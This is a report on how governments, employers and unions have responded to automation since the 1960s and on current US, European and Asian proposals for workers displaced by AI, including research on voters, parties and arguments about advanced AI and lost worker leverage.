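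Republicans are divided over taxing AI. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if the country taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere", and that he wanted the important decisions made in America, not China. Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, considers such a tax premature and argues that Congress should stick to tax reforms that would make sense whatever AI does to jobs.

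### Longer unemployment benefits

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposes building on the existing unemployment insurance system. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes his Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act as draft legislation, although several newspapers reported that he had introduced it. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet support it, as does the Economic Security Project, which began as a campaign for a guaranteed income.

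The draft would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary greatly between states. It includes a jobseeker's allowance for people not covered by ordinary unemployment insurance, such as gig workers. People displaced by AI could also claim Transition Wages while they retrain. Blake (2026) writes in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that they would get up to 26 extra weeks of support, but also cites a report that support could last two years. A separate draft would help pay for this by imposing an excise tax on data centres and ending some of their tax breaks.

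Ordinary benefits could last for 52 weeks, instead of the usual 26, once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. With this trigger already in law, Congress would not need to pass a new extension in each recession, as it has in most since 1958, or argue over when to end it, as it did in July 2020. Bennet's office gave the same reason for an earlier version, writing that the pandemic measures had done nothing to prepare the system for the next recession (Senator Bennet's office (2025)).

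However, American unemployment has reached the 8.5 percent threshold in only four slumps since the Second World War, which began in 1973, 1981, 2007 and 2020. For the rate to rise there from 4.0 percent, more than 7 million additional people would have to lose their jobs and keep looking for work. AI could eliminate a whole occupation without bringing the national rate near that level, and people who gave up looking or went onto disability insurance would not count as unemployed. If AI displaces workers one occupation at a time, Transition Wages and the jobseeker's allowance would therefore matter more to them than the headline 52 weeks.

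In 2022 almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply for unemployment insurance, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Some misunderstood the rules and others gave up on the application. Longer or larger benefits would not help them. The existing scheme also excludes graduates who have not found a first job, because eligibility depends on past earnings.

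Conservatives have a different objection. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute argues that nobody knows how many jobs AI has eliminated and that Wyden wants to revive a pandemic programme for people outside normal unemployment insurance. That programme was easy to defraud. The Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Much of the fraud happened because states had to pay applicants within weeks and, at first, relied largely on what applicants told them. A permanent allowance with proper identity checks should lose less to fraud, but states have little experience of checking the income of people without an employer.

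### Counting the layoffs

The bills with the most bipartisan support would mainly collect information. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, examines six bills introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026. All six focus on better data, training, or both. One would create a commission on the economy of the future, as Congress created a commission on automation in 1964.

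The Hawley-Warner bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report job losses and other workforce changes caused by AI to the Labor Department. The PREPARE Act would set up a research hub in the department, improve the department's forecasts, and make employers disclose when AI "was a substantial factor" in a mass layoff (Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025)). The act would also order a study of rapid retraining. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the act in July 2026, where John Hickenlooper, a Democratic co-sponsor, argued that "informed policy starts with good data", according to Senator Banks's office (2026).

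GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A company might cut 200 jobs because sales fell, and then find that AI lets it manage without replacing them. A company that stops hiring junior staff would have no layoff to disclose, although the payroll studies suggest that AI has had the most effect on junior hiring so far. GovAI also doubts that pilot programmes and grants could grow quickly enough if job losses came faster than in the past, and recommends stronger unemployment insurance and policies that can expand as job losses rise.

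Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a tax credit for companies worth 30 percent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. A company would have to spend about $8,300 on an employee to get the full amount. Many companies would claim the credit for courses they were going to run anyway, and it would not help people who had already lost their jobs. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, covers layoffs and labour market monitoring, but Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* reports that most of the debate has been about its plan to override state AI laws.

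### Wage insurance and Gates's letter

Several proposals have not yet been introduced as bills. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan 2026) sets out the details and cost of a scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. The economist Robert Litan and his colleague Lori Kletzer had proposed wage insurance for displaced workers in 2001. President Obama proposed a similar scheme in 2016, but Congress did not take it up.

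Judging by the results for older workers under Trade Adjustment Assistance, wage insurance works better than retraining. It suits a laid-off programmer who can find a job as a school administrator. But it pays only people who find a new job, so it would not help someone no employer wanted, which is the case Amodei and Musk describe. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, a November 2026 paper by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the scale of job losses does not justify doing nothing now.

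Bill Gates made the same argument in an open letter to Congress in December 2026, writing that AI's effect on jobs was still small but that if Congress waited until it was much larger, "it will be too late". One of the seven steps he listed for lawmakers' first 100 days concerned jobs (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). He asked for federal money to track job losses and retrain workers, for tax changes that favour employing people, and for lawmakers to identify work that should be "reserved for humans".

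Gates pointed to the job programmes of the Depression, the G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War, and the trillions of dollars spent during covid. The Depression programmes and the covid spending came after unemployment had soared. The G.I. Bill suits his case much better. Congress passed it in June 1944, a year before the war ended, partly because it feared that returning soldiers would find no jobs. Almost every voter thought the soldiers deserved help, and Congress knew roughly how many would come home and when.

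### What is already law in the United States

State legislatures have passed laws on AI at work, but almost none of these laws give money to displaced workers. As of October 2025, few bills on AI job losses had passed a state legislature and even fewer had become law, according to Bloomberg Law's *States Consider AI-Driven Job Loss Fixes* (2025).

New York went furthest in protecting jobs. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 regulates automated decision-making in state government and bars agencies from using it to displace state employees or cut their hours. The law resembles the dockworkers' guarantees, except that it has no income fund and covers only public employees. New York also added a question about AI to the form employers use to give advance notice of mass layoffs, but by autumn 2025 no employer had given AI as the reason.

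Illinois passed two laws in 2025 that reserve certain work for people. One bars companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, and the other bars community colleges from using AI in place of an instructor. Legislators justified the therapy law mainly as protection for patients, which is probably why it passed. California's legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. In 2025 he vetoed another bill that would have required employers to put a person in charge when they use software to help decide whether to discipline or dismiss staff.

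### Laws and rulings in Europe and Asia

European countries have mostly regulated how employers introduce and use AI. The EU's directive on platform work, adopted in 2024, requires a person rather than an algorithm to decide whether to dismiss a delivery rider or driver, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. An Italian law of September 2025 lets lawyers, accountants and other professionals use AI only to support work that remains mainly their own. In February 2025 a French court in Nanterre suspended a company's introduction of AI tools because the company had started using them before it finished consulting its works council, the elected body that represents staff. The council could delay the tools but not veto them.

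A South Korean law that took effect in March 2026 strengthened unions by allowing workers to strike over business decisions that affect their working conditions. Courts had previously treated restructuring as generally a matter for management. In January 2026, the union at Hyundai Motor had declared that the company could not bring any humanoid robots into its plants without an agreement. The law should make a strike over robots easier to defend in court, though it does not prohibit automation.

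In China, arbitrators and judges have used ordinary employment law to protect workers replaced by AI. An employer may dismiss someone if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work. The arbitrators decided that the change was foreseeable because the company had chosen to adopt AI, and that it could not pass the risk of that decision on to the worker. They found that the company should first have tried to retrain him, move him to another job or negotiate. In 2026 a Hangzhou court reached a similar decision about an employee who had refused a much lower salary after AI took over part of the job.

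A lawful dismissal in China normally costs the employer one month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful one costs twice as much. For someone with 15 years at the company, the rulings raise the cost from 15 months' pay to 30. This strongly deters employers from dismissing long-serving staff but does little to protect recent recruits, who appear to be losing the most in the United States. Chinese courts do not have to follow each other's rulings, but officials publish such cases to guide later decisions.

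### Basic incomes for other reasons

A few governments created income schemes without a work test in these years, though not because of automation. Ireland pays 2,000 artists €325 a week. It first tried the scheme in 2022, after the pandemic had closed theatres and concert halls, and later decided to continue it. In 2026 South Korea began paying residents of ten shrinking rural counties 150,000 won a month (about $100) to persuade them to stay.

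In November 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country with about 40,000 people, began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter, becoming the first country with a nationwide universal basic income. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped finance, partly as compensation for nuclear testing and partly under later agreements. The government wanted to ease the cost of living and slow emigration.

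## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No government since the 1960s has adopted any of the forecast policies in response to mass unemployment caused by machines. Governments, employers and unions did act in most of the eight episodes, but often slowly and usually for other reasons.

| Episode | Forecast or proposal | Mass unemployment? | What followed | How long it took | How long it lasted |
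|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple Revolution, 1964–66 | Machines would end most paid work, and disorder would force an income for all | No | Public service jobs for some of the unemployed | 7 years | About 10 years |
| Guaranteed income in Congress, 1969–75 | An income floor for families with children | No, though 8.5% in 1975 | A floor for the old, blind and disabled; a tax credit for low-paid parents | 3 and 6 years | Both still exist |
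| Shorter working week | 32 hours or fewer by the 1980s or 1990s | No in the United States; over 12% in France | No new American limit; a 35-hour week in France | Over 10 years of high unemployment | Still law, but looser since 2003 |
| Union guarantees | Machines would take members' jobs | Only in particular trades | Contracts that guaranteed jobs or pay | 7 years on the New York docks, 12 for the printers | Mostly until the covered workers left |
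| Retraining and aid in the United States | New skills would lead to new jobs | No | Retraining, trade aid and growth in disability insurance | 10 months for the retraining law; 7 years before any worker got trade aid | Trade aid closed to new claims in 2022 |
| Microelectronics in Western Europe, 1978–90 | Chips would destroy millions of jobs | Yes, mainly for other reasons | Early retirement, growth in disability benefits, a French minimum income | At once where schemes existed; 10 years for the minimum income | Cuts from 1985; the minimum income survives under another name |
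| Basic income and robot taxes, 2013–22 | Machines would make a basic income unavoidable | Not from machines; 14.8% in the pandemic | Emergency cash and higher unemployment benefits | 2 weeks | Under 2 years |
| Generative AI since 2023 | Unemployment of 10 to 20% by 2030 | Not by late 2026 | No federal law for displaced workers | – | – |

### The verdicts

The Triple Revolution and the basic income campaigners of the 2010s expected machines to cause mass unemployment. That did not happen, so nobody learned how governments would have responded. Generative AI has not caused mass unemployment so far either, although Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. Nixon's plan differs from the other cases because hardly anyone in Washington argued for it on the grounds that machines were taking jobs. The House twice voted for an income floor without the upheaval that the memorandum's signers had thought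 necessary.

Mass unemployment, whatever its cause, has occurred three times, in the United States in the 1930s, in Western Europe in the 1980s, and in the United States again in 2020. Governments responded each time, but mostly not as forecasters had imagined. Americans got work relief and social insurance in the 1930s, and European workers got early retirement and disability pensions in the 1980s. The payments of 2020 and 2021 came closest to a guaranteed income, but they ended within two years. The response was closer to nothing for particular groups, such as the young men who never got work on the docks.

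The forecasts of a shorter week failed more plainly. Most of them depended on rising productivity, and productivity rose almost exactly as fast as Daniel Seligman had assumed in 1954, but American workers took the gains as income. France came closer than any other country to the work sharing that forecasters expected from mass unemployment when it cut its legal work week to create jobs. It did so after more than a decade of high unemployment that few economists blamed on machines.

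### What workers at risk want

Most forecasters assumed that people threatened by machines would demand money or protection, and that politicians would provide it. Political scientists have tested the first assumption mainly by comparing workers whose jobs are easier to automate with those whose jobs are harder to automate.

Thewissen and Rueda (2019), in *Automation and the Welfare State*, used surveys of 64,639 people in 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. They scored occupations by how much of the work is routine, since computers take over routine tasks most easily. Office clerks scored highest, and general managers and drivers lowest. They then measured how strongly people in each occupation agreed, on a five-point scale, that the government should reduce differences in income.

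People in more routine jobs wanted slightly more redistribution. Support for redistribution was 0.05 points higher for each standard deviation increase in how routine a job was, roughly the difference between a building worker and a machine operator. That is equivalent to five people in every hundred moving up one point and the rest not changing. The difference between women and men was about four times as large.

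The link was stronger among people with higher incomes, who have more to lose. For someone on half the average income, it was less than half as strong as for someone on 175 percent of the average. Thewissen and Rueda think this could allow low-paid people in jobs that are hard to automate to ally with well-paid people in routine ones. But their surveys compare different people, so they do not establish that the risk of automation changed anyone's views.

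Experiments on how people respond to automation have produced conflicting results. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three and found that making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for preparing workers for it (*No Rage Against Machines*, Berkman Klein Center, 2019). In another experiment, fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution (*Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation*, Naked Capitalism, 2023). Those workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills.

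An experiment in the United States and Germany suggests one reason for the conflict. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people scientific findings about automation and jobs. The findings calmed people's fears but shifted the policies they wanted in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed beforehand. Opposite reactions can cancel out, so an average effect near zero does not prove that nobody reacted.

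In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) report that most people had a favourable view of new technology at work and did not want to slow it down. Those who were worried did want to slow it down, but there was little evidence that they wanted more compensation for people who lose out from it. Their demand is closer to the dockworkers' ban on automated terminals than to a guaranteed income.

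One possible explanation is that a job provides things that money does not replace. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A third of workers valued their job mainly for its own sake, and only about a quarter mainly for the pay. These proportions hardly varied with income. Most people said they would leave their job if they could keep their current salary as a guaranteed income, but a fifth said they would stay even if the guaranteed income were 120 percent of their salary.

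By their own account, most workers would be satisfied with a guaranteed income if it were large enough, but none of the plans that reached Congress came close to replacing a salary. Choosing to leave a job on full pay is also very different from losing it to a machine. People who valued their job mainly for its status were willing to leave for less than anyone else, apparently because many of them planned to start a business or find other work. They would lose that option if machines took the other work too.

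### Machines or foreigners

American workers displaced by imports got their own assistance programme in 1962 and tariffs from 2018, while workers displaced by machines got neither. One explanation is that voters care more about why jobs are lost than about how many are lost.

In the summer of 2018, Di Tella and Rodrik tested this with 5,685 Americans recruited online (*Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, 2020). Each person read a news story about a garment factory. In most versions the factory was about to close, putting 900 jobs at risk, and only the reason for the closure varied. Participants then chose whether the government should do nothing, help the workers financially, or restrict garment imports.

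| Reason given for the closure | Share who chose import limits |
|---|---|
| No closure (comparison group) | 9% |
| Mistakes by managers | 10% |
| New technology | 14% |
| Falling demand for the product | 15% |
| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |

A story in which new technology eliminated jobs increased the demand for import limits by 5 points, though tariffs would do little for workers replaced by machines. A story in which the jobs moved to Cambodia increased it by 20 points. The version about France differed only in the country's name, so the name accounted for the 6-point gap between the two.

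In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, about 70 percent of the comparison group, who had read of no job losses, already chose financial help, so the experiment does not show that Americans were unwilling to help displaced workers. Only the version in which managers were to blame raised that share significantly, perhaps because import limits would have rewarded the managers too. But the experiment did not offer the option of restricting the machines, which worried workers asked for in the survey by Gallego and her colleagues. Di Tella and Rodrik's sample was also younger and better educated than the country as a whole.

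Telling people about automation's threat to jobs does not seem to correct their view of trade. Participants in Zhang's experiments still opposed trade and immigration after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The political scientist Diana Mutz argues in *Winners and Losers* (2021) that Americans judge trade less by their own wages than by what they think it does to the country, and that many see it as a contest with foreigners.

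Politicians can change such views quickly. In 2014 Republicans and Democrats were about equally favourable to free trade agreements, according to the Pew Research Center. The Republican Party then changed far more than trade did, and by 2017 and 2018 barely a third of Republicans favoured the agreements, while more than two thirds of Democrats still did.

### Robots and votes

Machines may affect elections even if few people demand a policy against them. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that in the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump did better in American local labour markets where industry had installed more robots, even after they allowed for competition from imports. They calculated that if the use of robots had not grown in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency.

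The effect need not have been large to change the result, because fewer than 80,000 votes in total decided those three states. Almost anything that moved a few voters in the Midwest could have done the same. A comparison of places also cannot show whether the people who switched had lost their own jobs to robots, were neighbours of those who had, or were shopkeepers who had lost customers.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated the job each person would probably have had in the labour market before robots arrived, because someone who has lost an assembly-line job may now drive a van and look safe from robots. They measured each person's exposure by combining this estimate with how easily machines could do the job and how fast the country was adopting robots. People who were more exposed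 were more likely to vote for radical-right parties, which are best known for opposing immigration. The result held after the researchers allowed for voters' attitudes to immigrants, their cultural views and the effects of globalisation.

Displacement by machines probably moves votes, but not reliably towards parties that promise more generous benefits. Jacobs suggests that this is partly because benefits do not restore the standing that a job provided. In the survey, people who feared that AI would harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to believe that the system was rigged, and this link was stronger among those who valued work for reasons other than pay. But people who worked mainly for the money took the darkest view of AI's political effects to begin with and were the most in favour of redistribution, so people have grievances about both income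 and standing. The survey cannot show whether fear of AI causes distrust of politics or the other way round.

### Experiments on AI

Since 2023 researchers have asked whether warnings about AI would make people want the policies that forecasters predict. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Some read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a comparison group read no date. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang report that the warnings made people somewhat more worried about technological unemployment. Only the 2060 date had a clear effect on worry, possibly because people found it more believable. The warnings did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation,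 and a nearer date made no difference.

A larger experiment found bigger shifts in opinion. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. In the comparison group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Reading a pessimistic statement by an invented politician raised that share by 6.7 points, and reading an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. All three statements tested, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, so the bad news does not explain that increase.

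Few people acted on these views. About 43 percent said they would sign a petition about automation and AI, but only around 3 percent did. The effect of the statements on policy views had disappeared in a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants two months later.

Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers a video of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The video increased workers' support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for redistribution. It is a stronger treatment than a paragraph about the future, and the response matches the earlier finding that worried people want to restrain the technology.

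In *Rage against the machine?* (2025), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia studied how people in Britain reacted to generative AI in mid-2023. They found that self-interest did not explain what people wanted from government, and that people also considered how AI might affect others. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, the researchers think self-interest may matter more once companies use AI widely and it becomes clearer who loses.

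Officials have similar preferences. In surveys of local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023, 76 percent supported retraining people at risk from automation, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Universal basic income was the only proposal to meet strong opposition, with 58 percent against it. Congress also chose retraining in 1962, and the evidence for it has not improved much since.

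### What parties offer

Politicians could still respond before voters demand it, but so far they have mostly talked about something else. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, then used a language model to find those about AI and work and sort the responses that speakers proposed.

Investing in AI and helping firms adopt it made up 55.2 percent of the proposals, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, and training 20.6 percent. Compensation, which included basic income, shorter hours and unemployment insurance, made up 2.3 percent. Two of the three policies that forecasters have named since the 1960s were almost absent from debates about AI and work. The count may miss speakers who discussed unemployment benefits without mentioning AI. Even in 2026, less than 1 percent of all speeches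 discussed AI and work together.

Radical-right parties sided with the conservative and liberal parties that wanted faster adoption of AI. They did not present it as a threat to workers, although workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for them. Chueri and Törnberg had expected that these parties might see AI as a source of national strength. The parties also have no foreigners to blame when the technology is made at home.

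Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition. Democrats proposed most of the American bills that would spend money on displaced workers, at a time when they controlled neither the White House nor Congress. Their support for these bills is therefore a poor guide to what they would pass in power.

### What separated the larger responses

The cases differ most obviously in how fast jobs disappeared. American employers cut about 22 million jobs in two months of 2020. Chinese competition eliminated perhaps 2 million over fifteen years, or about 11,000 a month, a thousandth of the pace. In 2020 Congress sent money to most adults within weeks, while trade adjustment aid reached only a small share of the people who had lost jobs to imports. But rapid job loss does not ensure a quick response, as the years after the crash of 1929 showed.

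Gradual job losses led to large responses where someone other than a legislature could act. Dutch insurance doctors awarded disability pensions under existing rules, and New York's port employers signed a contract. A sudden, widely shared shock seems to matter mainly for passing new laws.

Whether voters thought the recipients blameless probably mattered more than anything else. The best comparison is within one bill, H.R. 1, because the Congress, the President and the state of the economy were the same for every group. Congress passed an income floor for the old, blind and disabled but dropped the one for families, whose parents might have been able to work. The Dutch and British pensions went to people whom doctors had certified as sick, and in 2020 the government itself had told people to stay at home. The comparison within H.R. 1 is imperfect, though, because the old vote in large numbers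 and Congress had been raising their benefits for years.

The visibility of the cause does not fully explain why some displaced workers got more support than others. Workers who could point to imports got trade aid mainly because Kennedy needed votes for lower tariffs. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, every participant was told the cause of the plant closure in equally plain words, but people reacted four times as strongly to trade with Cambodia as to new machines, probably because trade gave them someone to blame.

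Workers' power to disrupt explains the private contracts well, but not the laws. Dockworkers and printers could stop work and won guarantees, while elevator operators had little leverage because passengers could run the elevators themselves. Railway firemen could stop the country's freight, and Congress responded by banning their strike. The unemployed of 2020 could not strike, yet they received more than any union had won.

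### What the evidence cannot tell apart

The pandemic had nearly every favourable feature, including cheap borrowing and a president who wanted re-election. Each of the other cases lacked several of them, so nobody can say which ones Congress needed in order to act.

It is equally hard to say why the payments ended. Falling unemployment could explain the end of the monthly child payments in 2021 but not the lapse of the $600 supplement in July 2020. Inflation, renewed suspicion that benefits keep people from working, and a Senate majority with no votes to spare may each have been enough.

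The three episodes of mass unemployment had causes other than machines, so we cannot tell from them whether voters would treat people displaced by machines as they treated unemployed waiters in 2020 or would blame foreigners.

Research on voters and parties also leaves open whether parties are quiet about AI and work because voters care more about other things, or the reverse. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, from Free Systems, reports that AI was not among Americans' 20 most important issues in early 2026, although it was rising faster than any other. The speed with which Republicans changed their minds about trade suggests that party silence could be part of the reason. Battiston and colleagues found that two thirds of people wanted politicians to act, but that statements by an imaginary politician rarely moved anyone to sign anything. A real party leader repeating the message for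 years, as Trump did about trade, might have a much larger effect, but no experiment has tested that.

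## Does the record apply to advanced AI?

In most of the eight episodes, employers still needed nearly everyone, and governments had to help only the minority who lost their jobs. Advanced AI, meaning systems that approach or exceed human abilities, could take over far more of the work. Some writers expect societies to adapt to it much as they adapted to earlier machines. Others think governments looked after workers largely because they needed them, and that AI would end that need.

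### What adaptation means

People and firms adapt on their own, for instance when workers move into new kinds of jobs, and governments adapt by passing laws. Since the 1960s, new jobs have usually kept unemployment low enough that governments had little need for drastic action.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI without changing which systems exist or how widely they spread. A society can make a harmful use harder or more expensive (avoidance), stop the use from doing its initial damage (defence), or limit the consequences afterwards (remedy).

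Their examples concern elections, cyberattacks and AI decision-makers, but the scheme fits jobs too. The East Coast ports' ban on fully automated terminals is avoidance. Work sharing is defence, because it aims to prevent dismissals when a firm needs fewer hours. A guaranteed income is a remedy. Bernardi and colleagues mention in a footnote that compensation could leave workers better off than their old pay did, at least financially. This has happened once on a large scale. For four months in 2020, most unemployed Americans could draw more in benefits than they had earned.

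Bernardi and colleagues write that some adaptation arises spontaneously but that it usually takes planning. They note that governments needed decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. In the record since the 1960s, governments mostly waited for disruption before acting, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that mass discontent after a major disruption of the labour market would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

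Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation…* (2019) that AI does not call for "a completely new paradigm". He wanted training, help with finding work, more progressive taxes and stronger unions. He opposed replacing existing benefits with a universal basic income because those benefits go mainly to the poorer half of the population, so spreading the money over everyone would make incomes less equal.

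Furman's account of the past is gloomier than his conclusion. Among American men aged 25 to 54, the share working or looking for work fell from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016. Economists expect displaced workers to find new jobs in the long run, but Furman warned that the "short run" could last for decades. He put the recent decline at nearly 0.2 percentage points a year. If that continued for twenty years, almost 4 more men in every hundred would leave the labour force, possibly without the unemployment rate ever looking alarming.

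Furman trusts policy because other rich countries went through similar technological change with smaller rises in inequality and, mostly, smaller falls in men's employment. That is good evidence that governments can do better than the United States did, but it gives no reason to expect Congress to do so. Truth on the Market's *AI's Labor Impact Will Emerge from the Institutions That Govern Its Use* (2025) similarly attributes the damage from Chinese imports to institutions that failed to adapt to the scale and speed of the change. Both arguments make the outcome depend on politics, which the old forecasts predicted less well.

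Adaptation took most of a lifetime even in the Industrial Revolution, the usual example of success. British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1770 and 1840, while ordinary workers' real wages stagnated or fell. Vickers and Ziebarth conclude that although many past transitions went well, "none of these successes were foreordained".

### How much time there would be

If AI spreads slowly, people have time to change jobs and governments have time to correct their mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known case that it will. They argue that a new AI method has little economic effect until somebody turns it into a product and firms adopt it and reorganise around it. Electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years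 after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, and they expect people to spend more of their working time specifying tasks for AI systems and supervising them.

Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. That was before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents. By March 2026, according to Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate* (2026), expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than that of experienced professionals in 83 percent of comparisons, on tasks that took people seven hours on average. This is strong evidence about what the systems can do, but it does not settle how fast employers will reorganise,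 the step Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes that this step will be slow.

Slow change would make the record a better guide, but some people who lose their jobs could still get too little help. Coal towns and factory towns declined slowly, and the aid they received was late and small. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to compensate people who lose from automation and to strengthen the safety net. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They consider reform of slow-moving institutions much less certain than changes in how people use AI. Their example is American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

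By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan sounded more worried about government than about the technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they maintain that AI's effects on jobs will be slow, but they call the government's efforts to prepare for AI's risks "underwhelming". They were writing mainly about defences against misuse, such as cyberattacks. But they blame veto points that have accumulated in Washington over decades, and a bill to support displaced workers would face the same ones.

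In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects ordinary automation first and then a phase in which AI makes large amounts of human labour obsolete. On this view, the record since the 1960s may apply to the first phase but not the second. Retraining and wage insurance could look adequate for some years, and their apparent success would give Congress a reason not to prepare anything larger.

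### The argument about lost leverage

The most serious objection to relying on the record is that it comes entirely from economies that needed workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this objection in steps, which for governments run roughly as follows:

1. Governments serve people partly because people vote, and partly because governments depend on them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars.
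2. If AI does most of the work, tax revenue comes from the profits of AI instead of wages, and machines can replace many officials, police officers and soldiers.
3. A government then loses less by neglecting its citizens, and it can predict and suppress protests more easily.
4. Elections may continue, but the companies that own the machines can spend their wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion, which speeds up the replacement of people.
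5. People gradually lose the ability to affect what happens to them, even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

The forecasters of the 1960s would have seen a guaranteed income as the solution, but Kulveit and colleagues consider it a possible next stage of the problem. A government funded by its citizens has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. If it supports them instead, it has economic power over them. People might live comfortably on a guaranteed income for a long time while losing any say over the economy that pays for it.

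Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. Governments that live on oil money gain little by educating their people, and many don't, though some do. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource revenue of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog found that rulers in most Gulf monarchies, and especially in Oman, built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt.

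Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave the general theory in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich elite rules a poorer majority that usually cannot organise. Occasionally a war or a slump gives the majority a chance to revolt, and the elite must choose between force and concessions. A promise of money is not very convincing, because the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. Giving people the vote is harder to reverse, and Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century elites shared power as well as income.

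Some invented numbers show why AI might change the elite's choice. Suppose a revolt would cost the elite 60 percent of its income and has a one in four chance of succeeding. Preventing it is then worth up to

0.25 × 60 = 15 percent

of the elite's income. If surveillance and armed drones reduce the chance of success to one in fifty, preventing it is worth only

0.02 × 60 = 1.2 percent.

Drago and Laine expect something like this in autocracies. They add that rulers who have bought off their people can always go back to repression, so even a generous settlement might not last.

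### Did past concessions depend on leverage?

The union contracts fit the argument well, since the guarantees went to workers who could stop a port or a newspaper, but the public programmes fit it badly. Pensioners receive the most reliable guaranteed incomes in rich countries, although few of them work and they could not disrupt the economy by striking. The long-term unemployed who got the French minimum income and the jobless Americans of 2020 could not strike either. These groups had votes, public sympathy or both.

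Supporters of the leverage argument can fairly reply that in all these cases, most other people of working age still had jobs or expected to return to them soon. Employees paid for pensions and expected to draw their own later, and in 2020 Congress supported waiters whom restaurants would want back within months. Nobody has seen how a government treats a majority that employers do not want, so the record cannot refute this part of the argument.

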